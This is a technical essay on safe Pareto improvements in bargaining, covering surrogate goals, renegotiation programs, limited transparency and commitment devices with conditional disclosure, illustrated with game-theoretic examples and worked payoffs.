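# Safe Pareto improvements under limited transparency: conditional disclosure, trusted mediators and cryptographic commitments

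## What a safe Pareto improvement is

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to the way parties bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, and sometimes better off, whatever strategies they would have used without it. The concept comes from game theory and addresses negotiations that break down and end in war, an executed threat or another outcome that no party wanted. Much of the research concerns AI agents, which may be able to bind themselves to rules that others can inspect. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the first version in unpublished work at the Center in 2016. Tobias Baumann described it publicly in 2017, and Oesterheld later developed a more general and formal version.

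### Chicken, commitments and threats

A game consists of players, the actions available to each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that represents how much the player likes the result. One result is a Pareto improvement on another if it is better for at least one player and worse for none. An equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no player could gain by changing only their own action.

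In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each must dare (keep going) or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs, with A's listed first:

| | B dares | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| A dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| A swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Each driver does best to dare if it is sure the other will swerve. So one equilibrium favours A (5 for A, 1 for B) and another favours B. If each driver holds out for its favourite, both dare and each gets −9, the worst payoff in the table. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) call such situations bargaining problems, and include negotiations over climate change, nuclear proliferation and military disputes as examples. In a bargaining problem, daring stands for insisting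 on a demand (the share or concession a party holds out for), and the crash stands for two demands that can't both be met.

The drivers could try to fix this by flipping a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 3 to each on average. But if each expects to dare while the other swerves, each expects 5 and turns the coin flip down. They can't both be right, but the table doesn't show which of them is wrong. Asking them what they expect doesn't help much, since a driver gains by claiming to expect the other to swerve whether or not it believes this.

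A commitment binds a party to an action or to a rule for choosing actions. A driver who can commit to daring, and prove it in time, gets 5, but commitments can make things worse when both parties make them. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Neither can immediately check what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before they find out. Each could make a softer commitment ("60%, unless it turns out you have already committed to the same"), but it may reason that a rival who knows it will back down will demand more.

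A threat is an announcement that one will harm the target unless the target concedes, when one would otherwise have no interest in causing that harm. In an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026), Alice tells Bob that she will spend $100 on advertisements against his business unless he leaves the local market. If Bob leaves, Alice gains. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, both end up worse off, as in the crash in Chicken: she has spent $100 without removing him from the market, and his business suffers.

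### Instructions to representatives

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the standard framework. In its example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert where oil has been found. Each can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. If both send armies to take the desert, they fight a devastating war. A country without an army loses to a country that has one, so going armed is better whatever the other side does.

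Each of the two parliaments delegates the decision to a representative, a commission of strategists whose judgement it trusts above its own. By default, each parliament instructs its commission to do the best it can for the country. The parliaments can't predict what the commissions will then do, or even assign probabilities to it. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty.

This would hardly matter in a game with a predictable default, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. Each can instead instruct its representative to cooperate if the other's instruction is identical and to defect otherwise. Everyone can see that the resulting cooperation is better than the mutual defection it replaces, whereas in the desert example the default outcome isn't known.

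Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that the parliaments change the game and leave the commissions to play it. Both commissions must leave the army at home. If both sides then demand the desert, the commissions must treat that outcome as if it were as bad as war, for instance because their pay depends on it. The table shows each possible outcome of the original game beside the one that replaces it, with Aliceland's payoff first.

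| What the commissions do | Countries' payoffs, armed | Payoffs the commissions are told to pursue, unarmed | Countries' real payoffs, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions still face the same four combinations with the same numbers, so they have the same reasons to press or to yield. For the countries, the first row is now a harmless standoff instead of a war, and the other rows are unchanged. The countries therefore do at least as well in every row, and they didn't have to predict which row the commissions would end up in.

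Let Γ be the original game, Γˢ the game that the representatives receive instead, and Π(Γ) and Π(Γˢ) the outcomes they would reach in each. Let uᵢ be party i's true payoff, as opposed to the artificial payoffs written into the representatives' instructions. Then Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if uᵢ(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(Γ)) with certainty for every party i.

The phrase "with certainty" has to rest on something, because nobody knows Π. It rests on two assumptions about how representatives behave across games:

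- A representative never plays a strictly dominated action, meaning one that does worse than some other action whatever the opponents do. Deleting such an action leaves the rest of its play unchanged. This lets the countries ignore the unarmed options in the original game.
- Representatives play isomorphic games alike, once they have deleted the dominated actions. Two games are isomorphic if one turns into the other when somebody relabels the actions and rescales each player's payoffs (multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant). This links "both demand, armed" to "both demand, unarmed".

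*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) shows when these assumptions are enough to choose between games and when they are not. Suppose a friend of Alice and Bob decides which game the two will play tomorrow. If the options are Chicken or a flat $5 each, the friend can't tell which is better, because that depends on how Alice and Bob would play Chicken. But suppose the options are two versions of Chicken, one with an extra, dominated action and one without it, in which every remaining payoff x is replaced by 2x + 4. The friend should pick the second version, since 2x + 4 is greater than x for any payoff above −4. If Alice and Bob would crash in one version, they would also crash in the other, and the crash is less bad in the second.

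Both assumptions are open to dispute. In the journal version of the 2021 paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer concede that deleting dominated actions stops being plausible if the representatives can make commitments of their own or play the game repeatedly. The assumption about isomorphic games is open to an objection from focal points, the labels and bits of context that help people coordinate. For example, a river makes a natural border, but a relabelled game may have no river. They reply that any context that affects play should count as part of the game, so the two games would no longer be equivalent. That seems logically right, but it means the guarantee applies to fewer real disputes.

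A more basic objection is that the default may be predictable. The desert game is symmetric, so perhaps one should expect its single symmetric equilibrium, in which each side makes an armed demand a quarter of the time and war breaks out one time in sixteen. Each country's expected payoff is then 0.75, and both could get 1 by simply agreeing not to make armed demands. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that they chose a symmetric game only for simplicity, and that in many games it isn't clear which equilibrium to expect. The case for an SPI is strongest in those games.

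Each country's instruction must also depend on the other's. If Aliceland disarmed its commission unconditionally, Bobbesia could send an army and take the desert. So each instruction has the form "play the unarmed game if the other side's instruction matches this one; otherwise make an armed demand". Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such instructions can sustain any SPI in equilibrium, provided the default already gives each party at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. But an SPI only has to improve on the default. One of the parties might do better with some other instruction, so an SPI doesn't guarantee that everybody will want to join.

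### A surrogate goal in numbers

Some SPIs need a commitment from only one party. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a party gives its representative so that others aim threats at that goal instead of at anything the party cares about. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives a deliberately silly example in which Alice, who fears death threats, comes to care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her.

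Suppose B threatens to spend 10 units of money to do A 100 units' worth of harm unless A hands something over. A gives its representative a surrogate goal, so that it treats B burning 9 units of B's own money as exactly as bad as the 100 of harm. Both threats are now equally likely to work, but burning money costs B less if the representative refuses, so B threatens to do that instead. If the representative refuses and B carries out the threat, A loses nothing instead of 100, and B loses 9 instead of 10. The surrogate goal doesn't stop extortion, because the representative is exactly as willing to concede as before, and when it does, A still loses whatever the representative hands over.

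The cost is 9 rather than 10 because, at equal cost, B would have no reason to prefer the harmless threat and might go on threatening A directly. Oesterheld and colleagues also consider instead making the representative less willing to yield to threats of real harm. The drawback is that if a threatener overlooks the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence, and threatens A's real interests, the representative is less likely to yield.

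The discount can also leave A worse off. Suppose B wants something worth 30 to each side and always carries out a threat that fails. B gains on average from threatening real harm if the representative concedes more than 25% of the time, but threatening to burn 9 becomes worthwhile at about 23%. Between those figures, B now makes a threat where it would have left A alone before, and A loses about 7 on average. This range narrows as the discount shrinks. DiGiovanni describes the arrangement as an approximate SPI for a very small discount, and acknowledges that B's demands might rise very slightly.

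Baumann argues that a surrogate goal should not change how attractive threats are to extortionists. If it makes threats more attractive, it helps extortionists gather resources, and if it makes them less attractive, extortionists have a reason to punish the change by harming what A really cares about. He also notes that the surrogate goal works only if B believes the representative has it, but once the representative has the goal, it would rather keep quiet about it, since nobody threatens a goal they haven't heard of. It is therefore easier to announce the change before making it.

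### Simulated conflict

Two parties can apply the same logic to a whole war. They bargain as they otherwise would, with the same demands and the same willingness to fight. If they reach a deal, it stands. If they don't, they simulate the war that would have followed and commit to honouring the result, so the simulated winner takes the territory it would have won without anyone dying. DiGiovanni classes this as a form of renegotiation, in which parties keep their demands but accept a matching, better proposal when conflict is imminent, and cites single combat as a rough historical precedent. The commitment has to be strong because the side that loses the simulation may think it could win the real war. The simulation also needs honest information about each side's strength.

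### Fair division and folk theorems

Parties can adopt an SPI without agreeing on what is fair. Classic bargaining solutions, such as those of Nash or of Kalai and Smorodinsky, select a division by a criterion of fairness or reasonableness that the parties have to accept. Under the SPI between Aliceland and Bobbesia, if Aliceland's commission would have yielded the desert to an armed demand, it yields to an unarmed one, however unfair that may be. DiGiovanni sees this as protection against two ways a peace proposal can backfire. The proposal could push demands up, which makes conflict more likely, or push one side's demands down, which leaves that side open to exploitation. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that buying off a threatener requires a payment whose size reflects what one thinks the threatener would otherwise have done, which nobody can estimate. Parties may still disagree about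 which SPI to adopt.

An SPI also differs from a folk theorem, which describes the results players can sustain in equilibrium when they have some way to bind themselves or punish one another. Usually, these include any feasible set of payoffs that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself alone. In Chicken, each driver can guarantee itself 1 by swerving, so a folk theorem covers 5 for A and 1 for B, the reverse, 3 each, and every average in between. This shows what commitments make possible, but it doesn't solve the drivers' problem of choosing among these results. Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that agreeing on one result may require agreeing on how the game would have gone by default. An SPI avoids this difficulty by improving each possible result separately and leaving the choice among them unchanged.

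These SPIs require openness. The commissions in the desert must be able to read each other's instructions, B must be convinced of what A's representative cares about, and the quality of a simulated war depends on the military facts used in it. Parties often have reason to keep such information private, and extortionists can also benefit from being able to prove that they are bound by an instruction. Can the parties gain the benefit of an SPI while revealing less?

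## What must be visible for a threat to work, and for an SPI to work

Threats and SPIs both work only if one party learns something about another's commitments, but they require different knowledge. Hiding information reduces conflict only if it keeps a threatener from learning what they need to know while still letting the parties learn what they need for an SPI.

### What the target of a threat must know

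Suppose Alice threatens to advertise against Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. For the threat to work, Bob must know what Alice wants and what she will do if he refuses. He must believe that she will do it, even though the advertisements cost money she would rather keep once he has refused. He must also believe that she won't advertise if he leaves, because otherwise leaving gains him nothing. He must learn all this before he decides. These conditions are familiar from the economist Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining. A threat is legible if its target can verify its content and its binding force before deciding.

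If Bob never hears of the threat, he stays in the market and Alice gains nothing from making it, so a threatener normally wants the target to read the threat. But secrecy protects Bob only if Alice knows that he can't read her commitments. If she wrongly expects him to read them, she may commit to the threat anyway and then have to pay for the advertisements.

Threats weaken gradually as they become less visible. In the earlier example, B gains from threatening real harm only if A's representative concedes more than 25% of the time. Suppose the representative concedes to half of the threats it reads. B then gains on average only if the representative reads more than half of the threats B makes.

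### What a renegotiation program must check

Parties can leave renegotiation to programs that act for them. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate such renegotiation programs with two AI assistants that must settle on a time for a meeting. Each picks one of three slots, and the meeting takes place only if they pick the same one:

| What the assistants pick | First assistant's payoff | Second assistant's payoff |
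|---|---|---|
| Both pick slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both pick slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both pick slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They pick different slots | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each assistant insists by default on its own favourite, slot 1 for one and slot 2 for the other. There is no meeting and both get 0. Now each assistant puts its default inside a renegotiation program, and both programs propose slot 3 in place of any mismatch. Each program then runs as follows:

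1. Check whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, play the default against it.
2. If it is, work out what the two defaults would do against each other. Here they would pick slots 1 and 2.
3. Compare what the two programs propose in place of that outcome.
4. If the proposals match, play one's own part of the proposal. Here both pick slot 3, and each gets 1 instead of 0.
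5. If they don't match, do what one's default would have done against the other default.

Step 1 requires a program to recognise the other program's structure, for instance by comparing it with a template. Step 2 reveals the most, because it requires the other side's default, which shows how much that side would have demanded and when it would have yielded. Step 3 requires less, since a program needs the other's proposal only for the outcome at hand. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that each program can read the other's source code exactly, which they acknowledge is an idealisation.

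A party deciding whether to take part also needs to know how the other program would have answered a non-participant. If renegotiation makes conflict less destructive, a party may be tempted to demand more. In an example from DiGiovanni's research agenda, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor AI. A demands half the say. B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. If both renegotiate, they still make these demands, but after a clash each tries to take over without the device. This is better for A, provided B isn't demanding 80% because it expects A to renegotiate.

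A is looking for what DiGiovanni calls participation independence, which means that B demands the same as it would if A had not joined the SPI. A can check this in the code, because the program uses the same default in steps 1 and 2. If A saw only the demand of 80%, it couldn't tell whether B would have asked a non-participant for 60%. In their results on when parties have an incentive to renegotiate, DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that the parties can verify such counterfactuals precisely.

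Some researchers also want foreknowledge independence, which means that a party demands what it would have demanded had it known beforehand that the other side would not join. A party that demands 60% from everybody, participants or not, lacks this property if it would have demanded 50% had it known that the other side would refuse the SPI. Source code isn't enough to check for this, because it shows what a program does but not what its author would have written in other circumstances. DiGiovanni leaves open whether SPIs need this property.

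### Checking a goal instead of a program

A surrogate goal may require less checking. Before B chooses what to threaten, B has to know what the new goal is, how much weight it carries, and that A's representative has it. B doesn't have to read the representative's rule for when to give in, as long as the same rule covers threats against the original goal and threats against the surrogate.

In a 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni asks whether checking the change of goal could replace checking how a program would have treated a non-participant. The argument is that a representative that really dislikes the surrogate outcome has something to lose from every threat, so it has no reason to raise its demands merely because the threats no longer hurt A. But this works only if the representative sets the demands. If A fixes them first, knowing that a surrogate goal will follow, A has no stake in the threats.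 B may therefore have to verify that the goal changed before the demands were set.

If B doubts that the surrogate goal is real, A can compensate by reducing what B loses by carrying out the surrogate threat. Suppose again that B wants something worth 30, that B loses 10 when a threat of real harm fails, and that the representative concedes half the time. B gains 10 on average from threatening real harm. Now suppose B sees a 10% chance that the surrogate goal is a bluff and the representative would never concede to the surrogate threat. B will prefer the surrogate threat only if carrying it out loses B less than about 6.4, compared with just under 10 if B had no doubts. But reducing this loss also encourages threats. With a loss of 6.4, B would start making threats once a representative with the goal concedes about 19% of the time, instead of 25%.

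| | Threat | Renegotiation | Surrogate goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must see what | The target must see the threatener's commitment | Each side must see the other's program | The threatener must see the representative's goal |
| Content | The demand and the harm | Both defaults and both proposals | The new goal and its weight |
| Binding force | The threatener will do the harm after a refusal and hold back after a concession | Each program will run as written | The representative has the goal and makes the decisions |
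| Timing | Before the target decides | Before either program acts | Before the threatener chooses what to threaten |
| Behaviour in other circumstances | Only what follows each of the target's answers | What the program would have demanded from a non-participant | Perhaps nothing, if the goal came before the demands |

Anyone who can read a whole renegotiation program can also read a threat, but the reverse isn't true. Making all commitments harder to read is therefore likely to stop renegotiation before it stops extortion. Renegotiation also needs two successful readings, while a threat needs only one. If only one assistant recognises the other's program, it picks slot 3 while the other sticks to its default, and they still don't meet. Here that is no worse than the default outcome, but if the proposal were to lay down arms, only one side would be disarmed.

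### Hidden commitments can still collide

Secrecy also doesn't prevent two parties from committing to incompatible demands. In DiGiovanni's example, two AI systems can each lock in a demand for 60% before seeing what the other has done. Suppose, for illustration, that each gets 50 if both stay flexible. If only one locks in its demand, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both lock in, they fight and each gets 0.

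If one system assigns probability p to the other having locked in, its expected payoff is 60(1 − p) from locking in and 50(1 − p) + 40p from staying flexible. Locking in is better whenever p is below 20%. If each system puts the probability at 10%, each expects 54 from locking in and 49 from staying flexible, so both lock in and get 0.

If commitments were visible immediately, the slower system would see that its rival had locked in a demand for 60% and would accept 40% rather than fight. This would prevent the conflict, but it would also reward whichever system committed first and encourage a race to commit. A rival can exploit a softer commitment, which gives way if both systems have locked in, mainly when it can read that exception. A system that could keep the exception private until a clash occurred would avoid the fight without revealing in advance that it would back down, though the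 rival might still guess.

Readable code is not enough if the parties must choose their programs before seeing each other's. In the scheduling game, an assistant may expect the other to choose a program that yields only to one that always demands its own favourite slot. The best reply is then a program that always demands its own favourite. If both assistants reason this way, the meeting doesn't happen, even though each program can read the other perfectly.

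### Whether openness helps threateners more

Openness about commitments helps both peacemakers and threateners. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) makes this argument about cooperative skills in general. A party that understands another can find a deal the other will like, or find out what it fears. Being able to send believable messages and detect dishonest ones makes both offers and threats more effective, and the ability to commit makes both promises and threats credible. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024) accept that AI systems able to verify each other's decision algorithms may find aggressive commitments more attractive, but they expect the same ability to help with cooperative ones. Their guarantee against the worst bargaining failures assumes that every commitment is perfectly credible,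 a condition that also makes threats most credible.

Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless expect broad gains in cooperative skill to do more good than harm. They argue that gains in coercive skill largely cancel out when everybody has them, much as two chess players who both train stay about level, whereas gains in cooperation add up. They find this most convincing where coercion only redistributes wealth. For destructive abilities, they rely on deterrence and point out that nuclear weapons have made the leaders who hold them more cautious towards each other. The case of the two 60% demands counts against the claim that coercive gains cancel out, because the two systems have equal power to commit, yet both end up with nothing.

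They also suggest that some tools may favour cooperation, such as contracts that need several signatories, trusted mediators, and hardware that can verify observations. A renegotiation program partly fits this description, because it behaves like its default unless the other side has a renegotiation program too. But that default can be a unilateral threat, in which case A reads B's offer to renegotiate along with proof that B will otherwise trigger the doomsday device.

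### Between opaque and transparent

The philosopher David Gauthier called an agent transparent if others can see its intentions completely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, nobody thinks people are transparent, but others predict us well enough that we are at least "translucent", and firms or countries that deliberate in public may be more transparent than individuals. Gauthier argued that transparent or translucent agents do well to cooperate with those they expect to cooperate. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that the argument may hold only for a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. According to the encyclopedia, it is also unclear why anyone should expect an agent to carry out a visible intention if it would gain by ignoring it. Parties who can see each other's intentions therefore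 still need a binding commitment.

*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) gives a formal version in which each player has beliefs about how the others would react if that player changed strategy. In its example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued costs p. Each firm believes that its plan to sue would leak with probability ε and that the other firm would then sue too. A firm that sues gains r but loses εp on average, so it does not sue if εp is greater than r. If r is 1 and p is 20, a leak probability above 5% is enough to deter both firms, so neither has to read the other's whole plan.

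The model doesn't specify how such beliefs arise or whether they are correct, and it rules out little. Halpern and Pass prove that if each player is rational, believes the others would stay rational whatever that player did, and so on for beliefs about beliefs, then no player uses a strategy whose best result is worse than the worst result of some alternative. The same test then applies to the strategies that remain. In the game of Chicken from the previous section, daring brings −9 or 5 and swerving brings 1 or 3, so the test removes neither strategy, and both peace and a crash remain possible.

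*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) introduces a setting in which each player submits a policy to act for it, and each policy receives only a single number measuring how different the two policies are. A mediator might supply the number, or the agents might know that their policies came from the same code base.

The paper's main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player gets 3 if the other player cooperates, plus 1 if the player itself defects. Each policy has a threshold and cooperates if the observed difference is no greater than that threshold. This difference is the gap between the two policies' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate and each player gets 3. Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.9. Its policy now defects 20% of the time, which adds 0.2 to its payoff, but the gap of 0.1 makes the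 other policy defect 10% of the time, which subtracts 0.3. Its payoff falls to 2.9, so it does better by keeping its threshold at 1.

Coercion can still work when players have little information about each other. The paper proves that a suitable measure of difference can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent, even if the measure has only two values. In the proof's construction, the measure shows each player whether the other submitted the prescribed policy, and players punish any other policy. One bit is therefore enough to enforce a lopsided deal, and the outcome depends heavily on who designs the measure.

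More natural measures, under which a policy looks most similar to an exact copy of itself, give fairer results in some games. The paper shows that the best equilibrium under these measures gives both players the same payoff if the game is symmetric and each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other player does. Chicken is symmetric but fails the second condition, because daring is good if the other driver swerves and disastrous if the other driver also dares. Most threats fail the symmetry condition, because only one side makes them. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) identifies a further problem in a related model, where each player assumes that the other would copy any change of strategy with some fixed probability. It proves that some symmetric two-player games have no equilibrium at any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

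Agents can learn to cooperate using the difference signal, but not easily. Two neural-network policies that started out random and were each trained to do their best against the other generally ended up defecting. Policies reached partial cooperation only after pretraining taught them to cooperate with copies of themselves and exploit random opponents. Even full cooperation would not by itself be an SPI, because the difference signal doesn't show what either side would have demanded by default.

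### When inspection exposes weakness

Openness can also reveal more than a party agreed to show. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, study this problem in a model with a state B that might arm in secret and a state A that monitors it. Let λ be the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, k its cost, and τ the chance that monitoring catches it. Let S be the value that the two states would lose if their deal collapsed, and W the amount by which new weapons would improve B's position compared with being punished. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, B will keep to the deal without cheating in secret only if

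(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λW − k.

The right side is what B expects to gain by cheating. The left side is the most A can take away in response, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is detected. Suppose each attempt lowers B's payoff by 1 and succeeds one time in ten, W is 50 and S is 10. B then expects to gain 4 by cheating, and monitoring must catch at least a third of the attempts.

This sets a minimum for transparency, but there is also a maximum. Inspectors looking for banned weapons may learn how to attack a base, how good B's other forces are, or whom to recruit for a coup. Beyond some level of openness, A would gain more by using this knowledge against B than by keeping the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible, no matter how strong the temptation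 to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman's main case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Iraq feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Without full inspections, the United States couldn't be sure that the programmes had ended, and this contributed to the war of 2003. Iraq also planned to resume the programmes once sanctions ended, so this fear may not have been its only motive for obstruction. Between the world wars, the great powers limited the construction of large warships, which spies could count without inspections. But Britain resisted inspections of other forces because the inspections might reveal its weaknesses.

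SPIs face a similar trade-off. A party that reveals its default shows how far it would have given way, and one that supplies honest data for a simulated war may help its opponent win a real one. The trade-off is milder where the other side can check one narrow fact. Coe and Vaynman make this point about nuclear weapons, arguing that a ban on producing the material for them requires inspecting a few large plants, while a ban on turning that material into bombs could require inspecting many military bases.

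### Three tests

Three questions help to judge a design that limits disclosure:

- **What does it hide?** A design may hide a default demand, a military weakness, or the existence of a commitment. If it hides commitments until they take effect, it can prevent extortion and still allow two locked-in demands to collide.
- **From whom does it hide this?** Renegotiation requires somebody or something to compare the two defaults, but this need not be the opponent, who is the one most likely to exploit them.
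- **Can a party still prove a threat if it wants to?** Privacy that a party can give up at will offers little protection against extortion, because a threatener gains by giving it up. To prevent legible threats, a design must leave a threatener unable to convince its target even when it tries.

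## Commitment devices that disclose only to those who disclose back

Private information can lead to war when a party can't prove its strength without showing its opponent where to strike. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, propose a remedy for agents that can read each other's commitments. Each party submits a commitment device that discloses its private information only to parties whose devices meet a stated condition, which includes disclosing in return.

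### A war that inspections would not prevent

Their main example adapts a model of war by Slantchev and Tarar. Two countries dispute a territory worth 1. Country 1 offers country 2 a share, and if country 2 rejects the offer, they fight and the winner takes the whole territory. Suppose fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, and country 2 wins with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Only country 2 knows how strong its army is.

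A strong country 2 expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from war and accepts nothing less. A weak one expects 0.2. An offer of 0.6 therefore always keeps the peace and leaves country 1 with 0.4. An offer of 0.2 leaves country 1 with 0.8 if country 2 is weak, but leads to war if it is strong, and country 1 then expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If country 1 believes that country 2 is strong with probability q, the low offer gives country 1 an average of 0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.8 − 0.6q. This is more than 0.4 when q is below 2/3, so country 1 then makes the low offer, and a strong country 2 fights.

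An inspection would reveal country 2's strength, but the inspectors would also find a weak point in its defences. The weak point is in one of two places, which country 1 considers equally likely. Suppose that if country 1 launches a surprise attack on the right place, country 2 loses 0.3 and country 1 gains 0.2, while if it attacks the wrong place, country 1 loses 0.3. Country 1 would lose 0.05 on average by guessing, so it attacks only if an inspection has shown it the right place. A strong country 2 that let the inspectors in would receive an offer of 0.6 and then lose 0.3 to the attack. That would leave it with 0.3, so it prefers to fight, which gives it 0.6. Coe and Vaynman give the same kind of reason for Iraq's obstruction of inspectors.

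Now suppose country 2 can admit inspectors only if country 1 has already bound itself not to attack, and to offer 0.65 if the army turns out to be strong. A strong country 2 then gets 0.65 instead of 0.6, and country 1 gets 0.35 instead of 0.2.

If country 2 could prove its strength without exposing the weak point, it wouldn't need the condition. A strong country would show its army, and country 1 would take silence as a sign of weakness. But selective disclosure doesn't always work. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of a village whose warriors camp at a secret spot on a mountain. The higher the camp, the stronger the warriors. In a fight, the enemy will drop paratroopers as close to the camp as it can, but the village wants them to land far from its houses. The village can prove anything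 it likes about the camp's position, but if the camp is low, any such proof draws the paratroopers towards the houses. When war costs each side 0.1, villages with a strength below about 0.38 (on a scale from 0 to 1) keep quiet and end up at war. For villages between about 0.18 and 0.38, a peaceful split would have been better for both sides.

### Types, devices and the order of play

A party's type is its private information, which for country 2 means the strength of its army and the location of its weak point. The types come from a probability distribution that everybody knows. The parties face an underlying game, such as the dispute over the territory, and DiGiovanni and Clifton add a commitment game on top of it:

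1. Each party learns its own type.
2. All parties submit their devices at the same time.
3. Each device reads the other devices and decides which parties will learn its owner's type.
4. Everyone observes a shared random signal, such as a public coin toss, which lets the parties agree on lotteries.
5. Each device chooses its owner's action in the underlying game.

Each device has a disclosure function and a response function. The disclosure function takes the other parties' devices and returns a 1 (disclose) or a 0 (don't) for each party. The response function takes the other devices, the random signal and any types that others have disclosed, and returns an action. Disclosure is verifiable, so a party can withhold its type but can't misrepresent it.

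Conditional promises easily become circular. If two parties each promise to disclose provided the other does, both promises are kept whether both parties disclose or neither does. Some promises contradict each other, as when two firms each commit to charge strictly less than the other.

DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by making each device respond to which devices the others have submitted, not to what those devices do. If every device had a serial number, for example, country 2's device could disclose only to device 17. Once every party has submitted a device, each condition is either true or false, and none depends on what another device does. Each party also submits the same device whatever its own type, so nobody can infer the type from the choice of device, although the type still affects what the device does.

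The approach comes from *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010), which studies two players with no private information. Celik and Peters write in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* that models of this kind avoid an infinite regress by restricting the contracts the players may use. One drawback of the restriction is that a device will not recognize another whose serial number is unfamiliar, even if it behaves exactly like a device it does recognize.

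### The folk theorem and its proof

DiGiovanni and Clifton's main theorem identifies the payoffs that the parties can reach in equilibrium. They are exactly the payoffs that meet two conditions.

The payoffs must be feasible, which means that some rule for choosing everyone's actions, given everyone's types, would produce them. They must also be interim individually rational, which means that each type of each party gets at least what it could secure if the others punished it without knowing its type. Let xⱼ(tⱼ) be the average payoff of party j when its type is tⱼ, let t₋ⱼ be the types of the others, and let τ be a policy that the others use to punish j. Some single τ must satisfy, for every type tⱼ,

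xⱼ(tⱼ) ≥ max E[uⱼ(t, aⱼ, τ(t₋ⱼ))],

where the maximum is over j's actions aⱼ and the average E is over the types of the others. The punishers can adapt τ to their own types, which they share with one another. Party j has to choose its best response without knowing those types.

In the war example, the worst country 1 can do to country 2 is offer nothing and attack one of the two places at random. Country 2 then fights, and the attack costs it another 0.15 on average, so it gets 0.45 if strong and 0.05 if weak. The worst country 2 can do to country 1 is reject every offer, which leaves country 1 with 0.2 against a strong opponent and 0.6 against a weak one. Any peaceful division that gives each side at least these amounts is an equilibrium payoff.

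To prove that every payoff meeting the two conditions is possible, DiGiovanni and Clifton choose a target, meaning a rule that assigns actions to each combination of types and produces those payoffs. They then give each party a device that works as follows:

- It discloses its owner's type to every party that submitted the prescribed device, and to nobody else.
- If every party submitted the prescribed device, it plays its owner's part of the target.
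- If exactly one party, j, submitted something else, it plays its owner's part of the punishment τ against j.

These devices always have the information they need. If everyone complies, all types are known and the parties can carry out the target. If j deviates, the others still know each other's types, which is all that τ requires. Deviating also can't benefit j. Whatever device j submits, j faces τ and knows nothing about the others' types, so j gets at most the right side of the inequality above, which is no more than the target would have given it.

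The proof of the converse is shorter. Suppose an equilibrium gave some type of party j less than it could secure under the harshest punishment. That party could decline to commit. The other devices can detect that it hasn't committed but not which action it will take, so it can choose its best reply to whatever they do. It would then gain by deviating, which is impossible in an equilibrium.

### Why a weak country cannot pretend to be strong

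*A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) had already extended the earlier result to games with private information in which parties cannot prove their types. In that theorem, equilibrium payoffs must also be incentive compatible, meaning that no party, whatever its type, would gain from being treated as a different type. If μ(t) is the target for the types t, every type tⱼ must do at least as well under μ(tⱼ, t₋ⱼ) as under μ(sⱼ, t₋ⱼ) for any false type sⱼ.

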